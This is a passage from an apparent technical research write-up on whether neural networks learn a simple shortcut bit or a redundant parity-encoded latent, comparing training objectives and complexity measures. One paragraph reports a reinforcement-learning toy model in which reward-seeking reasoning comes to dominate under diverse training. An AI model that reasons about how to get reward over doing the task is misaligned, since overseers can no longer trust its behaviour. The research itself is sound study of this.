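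A sequential decoder predicts the bits in order and is given the correct value of each earlier bit. The first three relevant bits are still coin flips. If they are all 1 and Λ is 1, the fourth must be 0 to keep the number of ones odd. Access to Λ therefore lowers the loss from 20 bits to 19, while access to S alone lowers it to 19.680.

Predicting the fourth relevant bit from another chunk is hard because the network has to compute the parity of seven bits, four in the other chunk and three in the missing one. With the marker, it needs the parity of only four bits, S and the same three, and is right 82% of the time. A network might therefore use S to find the relevant positions and switch to the other chunks later.

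Another way to avoid the problem is to score whole chunks. We could give the network the true eighth chunk and a decoy that encodes the opposite value, and have it pick the true one. It would be right 50% of the time by guessing, 82% with S and 100% with Λ. The choice is worth 1 bit, as with the sequential decoder, and the network doesn't have to generate any random bits.

### Next-token prediction

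Language models usually learn by next-token prediction, in which a network predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it. For the strings, the sequence could be S, then the eight chunks, then Y. Of the 160 chunk bits, 152 are coin flips, unpredictable from anything earlier in the sequence, and the other eight are the last relevant bits of their chunks.

In the first chunk, only S can help with that bit, because no other chunk has appeared yet. In each of the seven later chunks, a network that has read Λ from an earlier chunk can predict the bit exactly, while one that relies on S still has 0.680 bits of uncertainty. Using Λ instead of S therefore reduces the total uncertainty by 7 × 0.680, or 4.76 bits per string.

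Under this objective, every new copy of the latent is also a new target. With n chunks, Λ helps to predict n − 1 bits in later chunks. For the same illustrative penalty of 2,000 bits, the bits saved on those predictions lower the switch point from about 2,940 strings for two chunks to about 420 for eight. A single chunk has no later chunks to predict, so it produces no switch through these savings. Reliance on the latent should therefore rise with the number of copies even if redundancy has no effect of its own. An experimenter could easily mistake this rise in a next-token model for support for the natural-latent account.

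The 2,000-bit figure is probably too high for this objective. To use S inside a chunk, a network has to encode which four positions are relevant. It then needs little extra machinery to read Λ from the completed chunk, so the marker is hardly simpler than the latent.

The order of the sequence also matters. If S comes after the chunks, it cannot help predict them, so the two variables compete only as predictors of Y. To study next-token models without changing the original contest, an experimenter can compute the loss only on Y.

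### Matching two views

Some training methods use no labels and compare two views of the same example, such as two crops of one photograph. The network has to give matching views similar vectors, called embeddings, while keeping the embeddings of different examples varied. Contrastive methods maintain this variety by pushing apart the embeddings of views from different examples.

In *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023) solved a linear version of one such method, Barlow Twins. It learns one direction at a time. Each direction has a number γ, which measures how strongly that combination of features in one view correlates with the same combination in the other. From a small starting weight s₀, the direction stays almost unlearned until about

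t = ln(1/(s₀²γ)) / (8γ),

then grows rapidly. Strongly shared directions come first. If γ is zero, the weight never moves from its starting value, and if γ is negative, it shrinks to zero. An embedding with d dimensions learns only the top d directions.

An experimenter could put S and four chunks in one view and the other four chunks in the second view, leaving the marker's place blank in the second view. Λ would then be the only information the two views share. If S were independent of Λ, its γ would be zero and the network would ignore it, however easy it was to read.

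In the recipe, however, S is correlated with Λ, so a marker in one view carries some information about the chunks in the other. If we give the linear model S and a decoded Λ as features, it learns a direction that puts about 0.29 times as much weight on S as on Λ. Matching views therefore reduces the marker's influence but doesn't eliminate it. The setup also departs from the original question, because hiding the marker from one view favours the latent.

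If the marker appears in both views, the two variables compete again. The stronger direction is the sum of S and Λ, with a γ of 1.64, and the other is their difference, with a γ of 0.36. From a starting weight of one thousandth, the difference takes about five times as long to learn as the sum, and a one-dimensional embedding never learns the difference. With each variable coded as +1 or −1, the sum is zero on every conflict example, so that embedding cannot show which variable is +1 and which is −1.

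This calculation treats S and Λ as equally easy to read. For very wide networks, Simon and colleagues extend the theory so that the order of learning also depends on which functions the network computes most easily. The network would then learn a marker bit well before a parity. On this theory, an easy shared variable can keep a harder one out of the embedding when there are too few dimensions for both, or when training stops too early.

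The same stepwise pattern appeared in ResNets trained on photographs with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. It was clearest when the initial weights were small, but it persisted at ordinary settings. But the linear theory would fail completely on the raw strings. No single chunk bit in one view correlates with any single bit in the other, so every γ would be zero.

### A theorem about many tasks

In the calculation with extra targets, a preference for simple models led to the latent. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) proved a more general result of this kind in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*. In their setup, every variable is a bit, written as +1 or −1. An invertible function maps d latent bits to the input, and a task is any function of the input that the network must compute exactly.

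Zhang and colleagues measure complexity by degree. Every function of such bits is a weighted sum of parities, and its degree is the number of bits in the largest parity it uses. Copying the marker has degree 1, and decoding a chunk has degree 4. If a network works in stages, they add the degrees of the stages. They assume that the learner minimizes this total.

For a single task, they prove that computing the answer directly never has a higher total degree than first recovering the latents. Several tasks, however, can share one recovery. If m outputs must each equal Λ, decoding a chunk separately for each has a total degree of 4m, while decoding it once and copying the result m times has a total degree of 4 + m. The direct method has the lower total for one output (4 against 5), and the shared method has the lower total for two (6 against 8).

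Their general theorem guarantees that, for representations that recover every latent, sharing wins once the tasks' combined reduction in degree exceeds d², where d is the number of latents. In the recipe, the latents would have to include S, Λ and the 152 free chunk bits, so d is 154 and the threshold is 23,716. The example with two outputs shows that sharing can win at a much smaller reduction when the tasks need only one latent.

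Having many tasks does not by itself determine which representation is simplest. If the tasks are a uniform random sample of all functions of the latents, every representation that keeps the necessary information has the same average complexity, because each makes some tasks simple and others complex. But if tasks that are simple in terms of the true latents are even slightly more common, the simplest solution recovers every latent, up to order and sign, as the number of tasks grows without limit. The proof requires some tasks whose target is a single latent. These can be extremely rare when there are many latents, and Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the requirement is often unnecessary.

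This proof does not depend on how many chunks encode a latent. The learner recovers the variables that make its tasks simple to express, which would include S and a free bit that appears only once. The theorem therefore explains how a network could learn to represent latents through simplicity bias alone. It does not cover a perfect shortcut, because it assumes that every combination of latent values can occur, and this assumption fails when S always equals Λ.

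Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to common objectives. They regard next-token prediction and contrastive learning as many prediction tasks at once. Reconstructing the whole input is often a poor choice, because copying each bit has low degree and requires no representation. They expect predicting the masked parts of an image to work better. For parity chunks, whether it does depends on the decoder, because a decoder that predicts each bit separately gains nothing from the latent.

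They also prove that the architecture has to suit the tasks. If the functions that are simple for the network are not the ones that are simple in terms of the latents, the network may learn a scrambled version of the latents. In a small experiment, they trained ordinary ReLU networks on polynomials, and the networks failed outside the range of the training data. The errors fell greatly when they replaced half the ReLU units in each layer with units that either square their input or leave it unchanged. A similar change helped a transformer predict the motion of objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes. These results fit the theorem, but the experiments measured prediction errors, not whether the networks recovered the latents.

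A similar trade-off appears in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards for its actions. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a separate toy model to study when training favours reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to get reward, over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In the model, reward-seeking can be very improbable at first and still dominate if the training is diverse enough. It resembles a latent that takes a long description but helps predict many targets. Its advantage comes from the variety of the training, so it doesn't have to be redundant in any one input.

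### Representing the latent and using it

An objective that makes a network represent the right latent may not make the network use it well. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, tested this with transformers that had to infer a new task from a set of examples. In one case, each example was a point and its value under a linear function. The function's weights changed from one set to the next, and the network had to predict the value at a new point.

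The weights in this task are close to a natural latent. Once they are known, the examples are independent of one another, and the weights can be estimated from any sufficiently large group of examples. But a transformer can also take a shortcut by comparing the new point with the examples and averaging the values of the most similar ones, without working out the weights.

To block this shortcut, Mittal and colleagues built a version in which the new point could not interact with the examples. One part of the network compressed the examples into a short vector, and another made the prediction from that vector and the new point. They compared it with a standard transformer on tasks including regression, classification, visual puzzles and gene-expression data.

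The bottleneck worked as intended on most tasks. A linear readout could recover the true latent from the short vector, although the training objective did not require this. The exceptions were mainly complex regression tasks, where the latent was hard to infer, and classification tasks that needed more examples.

But the bottleneck did not improve predictions under unfamiliar conditions. When the new points came from a distribution three times as wide as the training distribution, both versions failed on regression, though the standard transformer did slightly better. On classification, and on new combinations of familiar latent values, the two performed about equally well.

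The weakness was in the second part of the network. When Mittal and colleagues replaced it with the true formula for computing the answer from the latent, predictions under unfamiliar conditions improved greatly on most tasks. Adding the true latent as an extra training target made almost no difference, because the network had already inferred it. In the string experiment, an extra target equal to Λ could therefore lead a network to represent the latent without making its answers about Y more reliable on new kinds of strings.

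The bottleneck did make the latent easier to study. When the experimenters changed the part of the short vector that encoded the latent, the network's predictions changed to match the new value. They could not find a part of the standard transformer where a change had the same effect. But these networks predicted a single answer from a fixed set of examples, so the results may not carry over to next-token prediction, where a latent can help predict many later items in the same sequence.

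## Choosing a measure of complexity

The contest needs a shortcut that is simpler than the latent, so the recipe uses a single marker bit as the shortcut and the parity of four bits as the latent. But "simple" has several definitions that rank functions differently, so a result applies only to the definition the experimenter used. For example, evidence that networks avoid functions with long programs would not show that they avoid functions with high Fourier degree.

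Three functions are enough to show how the definitions differ. The first copies a single bit, and the second is the four-bit parity that encodes the latent. The third is majority, which Peters and colleagues define as outputting 1 when at least half of the four bits are 1. Ties therefore count as 1, so 11 of the 16 possible inputs give 1.

| Measure | One bit | Four-bit majority | Four-bit parity | Account it belongs to |
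|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | 12 to 16 | 18 | 28 | Parameter space |
| Gates, with exclusive-or allowed | 0 | At most 7 | 3 | Short descriptions |
| Gates, AND, OR and NOT only | 0 | At most 7 | 9 | Short descriptions |
| Fourier degree | 1 | 4 | 4 | Low-degree bias, kernels |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | Low-sensitivity bias of transformers |
| Linear pieces | 1 | 1 | 4 | Shah and colleagues |
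| Input directions needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | Morwani and colleagues |
| Leap | 1 | 1 | 4 | Speed of gradient descent |
| Local learning coefficient | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Parameter space, near one solution |
| Prequential code length | Measured | Measured | Measured | Compression |

### Program length and circuits

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a function's table of values. No general algorithm can compute it. It is also not very informative for four-bit functions, because a program can list any such table in 16 bits, and changing the programming language can alter the length by more than that. It is more informative for long inputs, but it hardly separates parity from majority, because a program for either one can count the ones and then check the count.

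Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore used a stand-in based on compression, called Lempel–Ziv complexity. It divides the output table into words, each the shortest string that has not appeared earlier in the table. If the table has T entries, the measure is log₂ T times the average of the word counts from reading it forwards and backwards.

With the inputs in numerical order, the table for four-bit parity is 0110100110010110. It splits into seven words, which are 0, 1, 10, 100, 1100, 1011 and a leftover 0. The table is the same backwards, so the value is 4 × 7 = 28. A function that copies the first bit has the table 0000000011111111, which has three words and a value of 12. Copying the second bit is the same kind of function, but its value is 16 because the measure depends on the order of the inputs.

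Parity scores highest here because 16 entries are too few for the compressor to exploit the pattern. Each extra input bit doubles the table's length but adds only a few words, so a long enough parity table would look simple. The compressor misses other patterns altogether. Valle Pérez and colleagues give the example of the digits of π, which a short program can produce but Lempel–Ziv complexity treats as random.

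The entropy of the table is easier to compute, but it depends only on the share of ones. It is 1 bit for both parity and a copied bit, and 0.90 bits for majority, so it wrongly ranks majority as the simplest of the three. Entropy also misses differences that affect which functions a network is likely to compute. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) examined a single-layer network with seven inputs and random weights. Among the functions that output 1 on exactly half of the possible inputs, which all have the same entropy, the seven most probable were those that copy one input bit.

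*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of their paper on varying the strength of the bias, also uses Lempel–Ziv complexity and reports that other measures give similar results. This is reassuring for the functions random networks usually compute, but less so for parity, because a sample of random networks is unlikely to include one that computes it.

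Circuit complexity measures either the number of logic gates a function needs (size) or the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output (depth). Copying a bit needs no gates. Parity needs three exclusive-or gates in two layers, and majority needs at most seven AND and OR gates in three layers. Without exclusive-or gates, parity needs nine gates and majority still needs at most seven, so parity becomes the more complex of the two.

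Valle Pérez and colleagues used a more restricted form, an OR of several ANDs. In this form, parity takes 31 operations and majority takes 11, not counting negations. If each gate instead checks whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, as a simple network unit does, a single gate can compute majority but not parity. An experimenter who reports circuit size therefore has to say which gates were used, and threshold gates are the most natural choice for a network.

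### Degree and sensitivity

The weighted sum of parities that defines a function's degree is known as its Fourier expansion. With bits written as +1 and −1, each parity is a product of inputs, and the coefficient of the product over a set A of inputs is

f̂(A) = E[f(x) · ∏ᵢ∈ᴀ xᵢ],

with every input equally likely. It measures how strongly the function correlates with the parity of the bits in A. The degree is the size of the largest product with a nonzero coefficient.

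Parity is a single product of four bits, so its degree is 4. Majority also has degree 4, because its four-bit product has a nonzero coefficient, 3/8 in size. But degree doesn't measure how much each product contributes. The squared coefficients of a function with outputs of +1 and −1 always sum to 1. In majority, single bits contribute 56% of that total and the four-bit product only 14%, compared with 100% in parity.

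Sensitivity captures it. It adds up, over all input positions, the probability that flipping that bit changes the output:

I[f] = Σᵢ Pr(f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)).

A function's sensitivity equals the average number of bits per product in its expansion, weighted by the products' squared coefficients. Copying a bit has a sensitivity of 1, majority 1.5 and parity 4, the maximum for four bits. *A measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* also ranks parity and its opposite as the most difficult functions, using a measure based on flipping single bits.

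Sensitivity also limits how often noise changes the output. If each bit flips with probability p, the output changes with probability at most p × I[f]. At 5% noise per bit, this limit is 5% for the marker and 20% for the latent in one chunk. The latent's actual error rate is about 17%.

Theories of training use both measures. Zhang and colleagues note that degree approximates Kolmogorov complexity if one treats each parity as code whose length is the number of bits it uses. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) reports that certain networks tend to learn small products before larger ones, although predictions based on the influence of single bits did not hold for every architecture. Peters and colleagues attribute transformers' behaviour on noisy inputs to a bias toward low sensitivity, a bias that LSTMs lack. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational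 abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses degree and sensitivity together as proxies for computational complexity, which is sensible because the two can disagree as much as they do on majority.

### Linear pieces and input directions

Shah and colleagues measure complexity by counting linear pieces. By this measure, a copied bit needs one threshold. Majority also needs one, since it depends only on whether the number of ones is above or below 1.5. Parity needs four, at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 ones. *Sometimes less is more* points out that this count is hard to obtain outside toy datasets.

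Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, use a definition that works on real data. They split the input space into a small set of directions P and everything perpendicular to it. A network has their form of simplicity bias if two things are true:

1. Combining the P part of one input with the remainder of another almost always leaves the prediction for the first input unchanged.
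2. A separate network trained only on the remainder is nearly as accurate as the original.

The measure of complexity is the number of directions in P. P consists of the strongest directions in the first layer's weights. The effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), gives an estimate of how many directions matter, where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total squared strength. For example, four equally strong directions have an effective rank of 4.

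Small networks were trained on 2,048 features from an image classifier with fixed weights. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, 150 directions in these features were enough to determine most of the network's predictions. Swapping everything else between images changed 13% of the predictions, while swapping the 150 directions changed nearly all of them. A new network trained without those directions reached 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for the original. On a smaller dataset of land and water birds, the network used three directions, and a new one trained without them lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

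Morwani and colleagues also proved a result relevant to redundancy. They assume that the features are independent given the label, which is the mediation condition with the label as the mediator. In their setup, one feature separates the classes with a single threshold. No other feature does, but at least one other determines the label nonlinearly. If all the others determine the label, the label is an exact natural latent over them.

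The theorem covers networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU units. If training converges, the network uses only the linear feature, however many nonlinear features there are. Shah and colleagues proved this for a single slab, and the theorem extends their result to any number of copies.

The theorem requires the linear feature to put every example at least 1 unit from the threshold, while the other features include 0 for one class and −1 and +1 for the other class. The corresponding proof for networks whose weights barely move during training covers a narrower dataset and requires a distance of at least 7. Neither proof rules out a different result when the shortcut is faint. Neither covers parity chunks, because the bits in a chunk are not independent given the label.

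The number of directions has a serious flaw as a measure for the contest. A copied bit, majority and parity can all have a value of 1, because each depends on one weighted sum of the input. A trained network might use up to four directions for a parity, but that is still few out of 161. A network that decodes one chunk also leaves an equally accurate marker in the remainder, so by this definition it has simplicity bias just as much as a network that copies the marker.

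### Leaps, and why parity divides the measures

The leap describes the extent to which a function can be learned in small stages. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) defines it as the largest number of new bits that any product in the function's Fourier expansion introduces, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible.

Parity has only one product, which introduces four bits at once, so its leap is 4. Majority contains each bit as a separate term, so its leap is 1. A staircase function of four bits has the same degree as parity, but its leap is 1 because each product adds only one new bit to those the network has already learned.

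Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a fully connected network with d inputs learns such a function in roughly d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps of stochastic gradient descent, ignoring logarithmic factors, if each step uses a new example. They proved a version for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and some restrictions on training. In a simulation with 100 inputs, a network learned a function with terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. Its test error stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the network learned the next group of bits.

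Kernel methods use a fixed set of features, so they cannot take advantage of a staircase. The number of examples or features they need grows at least as fast as d raised to the degree. Degree is therefore the better measure for learners with fixed features, while leap is better for networks that learn their own.

For the 161-bit strings, the conjecture suggests that learning the marker takes about 161 steps and learning a four-bit parity takes about 161³, or 4.2 million. These estimates are rough, because the theory describes only how the time grows with d and assumes independent input bits. If a chunk had six relevant bits instead of four, specifying their positions among twenty would take 15.2 bits instead of 12.2. The program would be only 3 bits longer, but the estimated number of training steps would grow by a factor of 161², or about 26,000.

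Parity over many bits thus has a very short program but high degree, high sensitivity and a large leap. It is easy to compute, but gradient descent has difficulty finding it because no smaller group of its bits provides any information about the answer. The hypotheses that networks favour short programs and that they favour low-degree functions can therefore lead to different predictions about the same latent.

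Limiting a program's running time does not remove the disagreement. Epiplexity, a measure that Finzi and colleagues proposed in 2026, does include such a limit. As *Compositional Objectives* (2026) sets it out, it is the length of the program that minimises

ℓ(P) + E[−log₂ p_P(D)]

among programs that run within a time T, where ℓ(P) is the program's length and the other term is the cost of encoding the data D with it. A program with the parity's positions already written in is short and fast, so it satisfies any reasonable limit. Epiplexity does not count the work of discovering those positions.

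The leap is more useful for ranking functions than for predicting how long a particular run will take. In *Sometimes less is more*, fully connected networks matched the transformers described earlier, learning a parity of eight out of sixteen bits from 8,000 examples in at most 10,000 steps. The formula for training on new examples would suggest 16⁷, or about 270 million steps, but these networks reused examples, processed 256 at a time and used the Adam optimiser. With ten times as many examples, they also learned a parity of eleven out of twenty-two bits.

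### The local learning coefficient

The parameter-space account compares how many parameter settings compute each function. Counting them is impossible for a large network, but one can estimate how quickly they run out near a particular solution. This is the idea behind the local learning coefficient, λ, which comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. Close to a solution, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks approximately as

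V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings work almost as well. If a model has one parameter w and its loss near a solution is w², the settings with loss within ε of the minimum span a width of 2ε^(1/2), and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. In an ordinary statistical model where every parameter has its own effect, λ is half the number of parameters. Networks usually have a lower λ because many changes to their weights cancel out.

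To estimate it, one starts from a trained network and takes noisy gradient steps that also pull the parameters back towards where they started. For N training examples, the estimate is

λ ≈ N · (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at the solution) / ln N,

with the loss in natural units and the noise set to match the factor of ln N.

The coefficient is a property of a particular solution in a particular architecture, so a copied bit, majority and parity have no fixed values. An experimenter would train separate networks on each variable and compare the estimated coefficients. If both variables fit the data equally well, the theory gives Bayesian odds of about N^(λ_Λ − λ_S) in favour of the shortcut, where Λ is the latent and S is the shortcut. These odds change with the amount of data, N, unlike the odds in Valle Pérez and colleagues' account. Both accounts apply to trained networks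 only if gradient descent behaves roughly like Bayesian sampling.

### Prequential code length

Prequential coding measures complexity by how much data a network needs before it predicts well. As in the earlier compression example, Alice sends labels to Bob, who already has the strings. Both start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. Alice sends the labels in order, encoding each one with the network's current predictions. After Bob decodes a label, both train on all the labels sent so far, so their networks still match for the next one.

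Let pᵢ be the network trained on the first i − 1 labels. The total cost is

L_preq = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ|xᵢ).

Nobody sends any weights, but Bob finishes with the trained network, p_N. If he had owned that network from the start, the same labels would have cost Σᵢ −log₂ p_N(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits. The difference is the price of acquiring it:

L(p_N) ≈ Σᵢ [−log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ|xᵢ) + log₂ p_N(yᵢ|xᵢ)].

This measure is the area between the learning curve and its final level on a graph of loss against the number of examples. Marty and colleagues used it to measure model complexity in their switch-point formula.

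Retraining after every label would take too long, so experimenters divide the labels into blocks, usually of increasing size. They encode the first block at 1 bit per label if there are two classes. For each later block, they train a network on all the earlier blocks and use it to encode that block's labels.

The following example uses four blocks and invented but plausible losses. In each column, only one variable carries information about the target, and it predicts the target correctly 90% of the time, so the lowest possible loss is 0.469 bits.

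| Labels in block | Examples already seen | Shortcut: loss per label | Shortcut: excess bits | Latent: loss per label | Latent: excess bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.000 | 53 | 1.000 | 53 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.489 | 18 | 1.000 | 478 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.471 | 6 | 1.000 | 1,593 |
| 12,000 | 4,000 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.519 | 600 |
| Total | | | 77 | | 2,724 |

Each excess is the number of labels multiplied by how far the loss exceeds 0.469. In the second block, for example, the latent's excess is 900 × 0.531, or 478 bits. The network learns nothing about the latent from its first 1,000 examples, and this delay accounts for most of the total. The first block adds 53 bits to each variable's total, whatever the variable is, so there is reason to keep that block small.

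The choice of final loss can change the result considerably. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the final network's loss on its training labels, whereas *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* subtracts its loss on test data. If a network memorised all 16,000 noisy labels, its training loss would be close to zero, and subtracting it would give code lengths of about 7,581 bits for the shortcut and 10,228 for the latent. The difference between them would be the same as with the test loss, but the latent would appear only 1.3 times as complex as the shortcut instead of 35 times. The test loss is therefore the better choice for the recipe.

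If a network never learns the latent, its loss stays at 1 bit throughout training, so its excess over its final loss is zero. An impossible task then appears to have no complexity. The calculation is valid only if the network has converged.

The number of training steps must also grow with the data. In *Sometimes less is more*, a transformer trained for 10,000 steps on a noiseless parity feature spanning 18 bits reached 75.7% test accuracy with 8,000 examples but only 50.1% with 80,000. Training for more steps on the larger dataset raised accuracy to 100%. In a code length based on the 10,000-step runs, slow optimisation would have looked like a need for more data.

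Yang and colleagues give prequential coding a firmer theoretical basis. They prove that the expected excess is at least as large as the average description length of the trained weights, under a code that assigns short descriptions to weights the training procedure often produces. The proof assumes that the network fits its labels well but does not memorise them so thoroughly that they can be identified from the weights. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, three of 99 networks had a negative excess, which cannot be a length. All three had fitted less than a quarter of their training labels. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a similar calculation to estimate epiplexity and acknowledges that the calculation is crude and not rigorous.

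Prequential length is also related to the local learning coefficient, λ. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the excess loss after i examples is about λ/i nats. The sum over N examples is about λ ln N, so a solution with a lower coefficient has a shorter code.

### Comparisons on trained networks

Recent studies test complexity measures by how well they predict a network's performance on new data. Yang and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and compared several measures with the gap between training and test accuracy. The correlation with this gap was 0.92 for prequential excess and 0.08 for an estimate of how much information the weights held about the training data. The next-highest correlation, 0.72, was for a measure that also took account of the network's internal representations.

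*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) extends the idea of degree to ordinary networks by fitting a polynomial to the functions they compute. The polynomial's effective degree tracked performance on new data throughout training, and predicted it better than sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises around a solution. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes defining complexity by the relative size of a function's highest-order derivatives, and observes that earlier studies used the sensitivity of the output as a substitute.

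These results are a reason to take prequential length and degree seriously, but they do not show which measure predicts whether a network learns a shortcut or a latent. In the recipe, a network that copies the marker and one that decodes a chunk have the same accuracy on ordinary test strings, so a measure could predict test accuracy perfectly without distinguishing them.

### The circularity objection

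The compression account uses "simple" to mean "learnable from few examples", so the claim that networks prefer simple features can sound true by definition. If no result could show that claim to be false, an experiment can't test it against the natural-latent account.

How serious this circularity is depends on where the measurement comes from. If an experimenter trains a network on both variables and calls the one it learns first the simpler one, the claim that networks favor the simpler variable is empty. If the code lengths come from separate runs, in which only one variable carries information about the target, the claim is a prediction that can fail. A network might learn the marker faster when each variable is tested separately but rely on the chunks when both are available. Even if the prediction holds, it doesn't explain why the network learned one variable faster in the separate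 runs.

Measures computed from the function alone, such as program length, circuit size, degree, sensitivity and the number of linear pieces, avoid the objection because they do not depend on what any network does. But they may have little to do with how networks learn. For example, majority is no simpler than parity when measured by degree, though a network can start learning majority from any single bit. These measures also depend on choices such as the programming language, the set of gates or the order of the inputs.

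The leap falls in between. It needs no training run, so nobody can adjust it to fit a result, but Abbe and colleagues designed it to describe the speed of gradient descent. A correct prediction from it would therefore be stronger evidence for their theory of learning speed than for a general preference for simplicity.

Experimenters measure the number of input directions and the local learning coefficient on a trained network. If that network could use either the shortcut or the latent during training, the measurements describe the solution it has already learned. They can serve as predictions only if they come from networks trained on each variable separately.

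The choice of measure is especially important when the number of copies varies. The degree of a chunk's parity is 4 whether one chunk encodes the latent or eight do, but the latent's prequential length may fall as copies are added, if they help the network find the relevant bits. If reliance on the latent rises with the number of copies, someone who reported only degree would see a preference for redundancy at constant complexity, while someone who reported only prequential length might see ordinary simplicity bias. Reporting both lets a reader check whether reliance rose more than the fall in prequential length would predict.

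The experimenter should therefore choose two measures before any run, one independent of training and one based on learning, and report both whatever the outcome. For the recipe, Fourier degree and prequential code length are a reasonable pair. The experimenter should also fix the details of the code length in advance, including the architecture, optimiser, block sizes, number of training steps per block and data used for the final loss.

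## Controlling for how easily each variable is learned

Adding copies of a variable makes it more redundant, but usually also makes it easier to learn. If a network relies more on the latent when more chunks encode it, gradient descent may have found the latent sooner, and redundancy in the theorem's sense may have had no effect. A test of the natural-latent account has to separate these explanations, or at least measure how much of the preference can be explained by ease of learning.

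### Eight copies of a plain bit

The problem arises even in a linear model. Suppose the model receives one copy of S and eight copies of Λ, all already decoded to +1 or −1, and outputs their weighted sum. Each training step changes the weights of all eight copies of Λ, so Λ's total contribution to the output grows eight times as fast as it would with one copy.

Kernels make this precise. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how much a training step on one input, x′, changes the output for another input, x. For the linear model, it is

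k(x, x′) = S S′ + 8 Λ Λ′.

If S and Λ are independent, they are eigenfunctions of this kernel, so the network learns each one at a constant rate proportional to its eigenvalue, which is 1 for S and 8 for Λ. With squared-error loss, the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue κ shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) applies this standard result to shortcuts. By the time training has removed half of the error that depends on S, only 1/256 of the error that depends on Λ is left.

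Multiplying each copy of Λ by 1/√8 removes the advantage, because each copy then adds (1/√8)² = 1/8 to the kernel and the eight copies together add 1, the same as S.

The advantage matters most when S and Λ always agree in training. Starting from zero, the linear model gives all nine inputs the same weight, 1/9. On a conflict example where Λ is 1 and S is −1, its output is 8/9 − 1/9, or 0.78, so it follows Λ. With n copies of Λ, the output is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0 for one copy, 0.33 for two and 0.60 for four.

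If an experimenter records only the sign of the output, the model goes from a tie at one copy to complete reliance on the latent at two or more. The natural-latent account predicts the same jump, but here the jump comes from adding up weights, so the experimenter should also record the size of the output.

When S and Λ make independent errors, as in the recipe, extra copies of Λ affect the linear model's weights during training but not their final values. After enough training, S and Λ each have a total weight of about 0.49. If training stops early, Λ has more total weight than S.

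### Why rescaling does not settle parity chunks

The 1/√8 correction works for plain copies in a linear model. In a parity chunk, no single bit correlates with Λ, so a linear model learns nothing about Λ from eight chunks at any scale. A kernel that can represent the latent has to include products of four bits, and scaling affects those products differently from single bits.

The kernel k(x, x′) = (x · x′)⁴, with all bits coded as +1 or −1, contains eight products of four bits that equal Λ up to a fixed sign, one from each chunk. The eigenvalue for Λ is therefore eight times as large as with one chunk, just as for plain copies. But each product contains four bits and appears once for x and once for x′, so multiplying every chunk bit by c multiplies the eigenvalue by c⁸. Setting c = 1/√8 divides the eigenvalue by 4,096. This would leave the latent with 1/512 of the eigenvalue it has with a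 single unscaled chunk, replacing a modest advantage with a severe handicap.

The right factor for this kernel is 8^(−1/8), or about 0.77. A real network's kernel mixes products of many sizes, so no single factor corrects them all.

Unlike a fixed kernel, a trained network also searches for the relevant bits, and it needs to find only one chunk's positions. If the search times were independent and varied widely, as in an exponential distribution, the fastest of eight searches would take an eighth as long on average as a single search. If every search took about the same time, eight copies would save almost no time. The experimenter cannot tell from theory which case is closer to the truth for a given network, and so has to measure it.

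### When availability outweighs predictivity

Hermann and colleagues conducted the most systematic study of ease of extraction, building a generator that varies it separately from predictivity. The generator picks a class, +1 or −1, and draws two numbers, the shortcut and the "core" variable, from normal distributions whose means have the same sign as the class. Moving a mean further from zero makes the sign of that number predict the class more reliably. In the main experiments, the core variable's sign matched the class 90% of the time.

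Amplification and nesting control availability. Amplification multiplies a variable by a factor α before writing it along a random direction in a 100-dimensional input. It also covers replication, because a vector of eight copies of a number has the same length as one copy multiplied by √8, or about 2.8. Nesting is the number of random tanh layers that the variable passes through.

Hermann and colleagues trained their default network, which had eight layers of 128 ReLU units, on 3,200 examples. They then tested it on 900 combinations of the two variables, including many in which the variables disagreed, and compared its reliance on the shortcut with that of an ideal classifier. Networks favoured the more available variable when both were right 90% of the time. If the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they favoured it even though it was less predictive.

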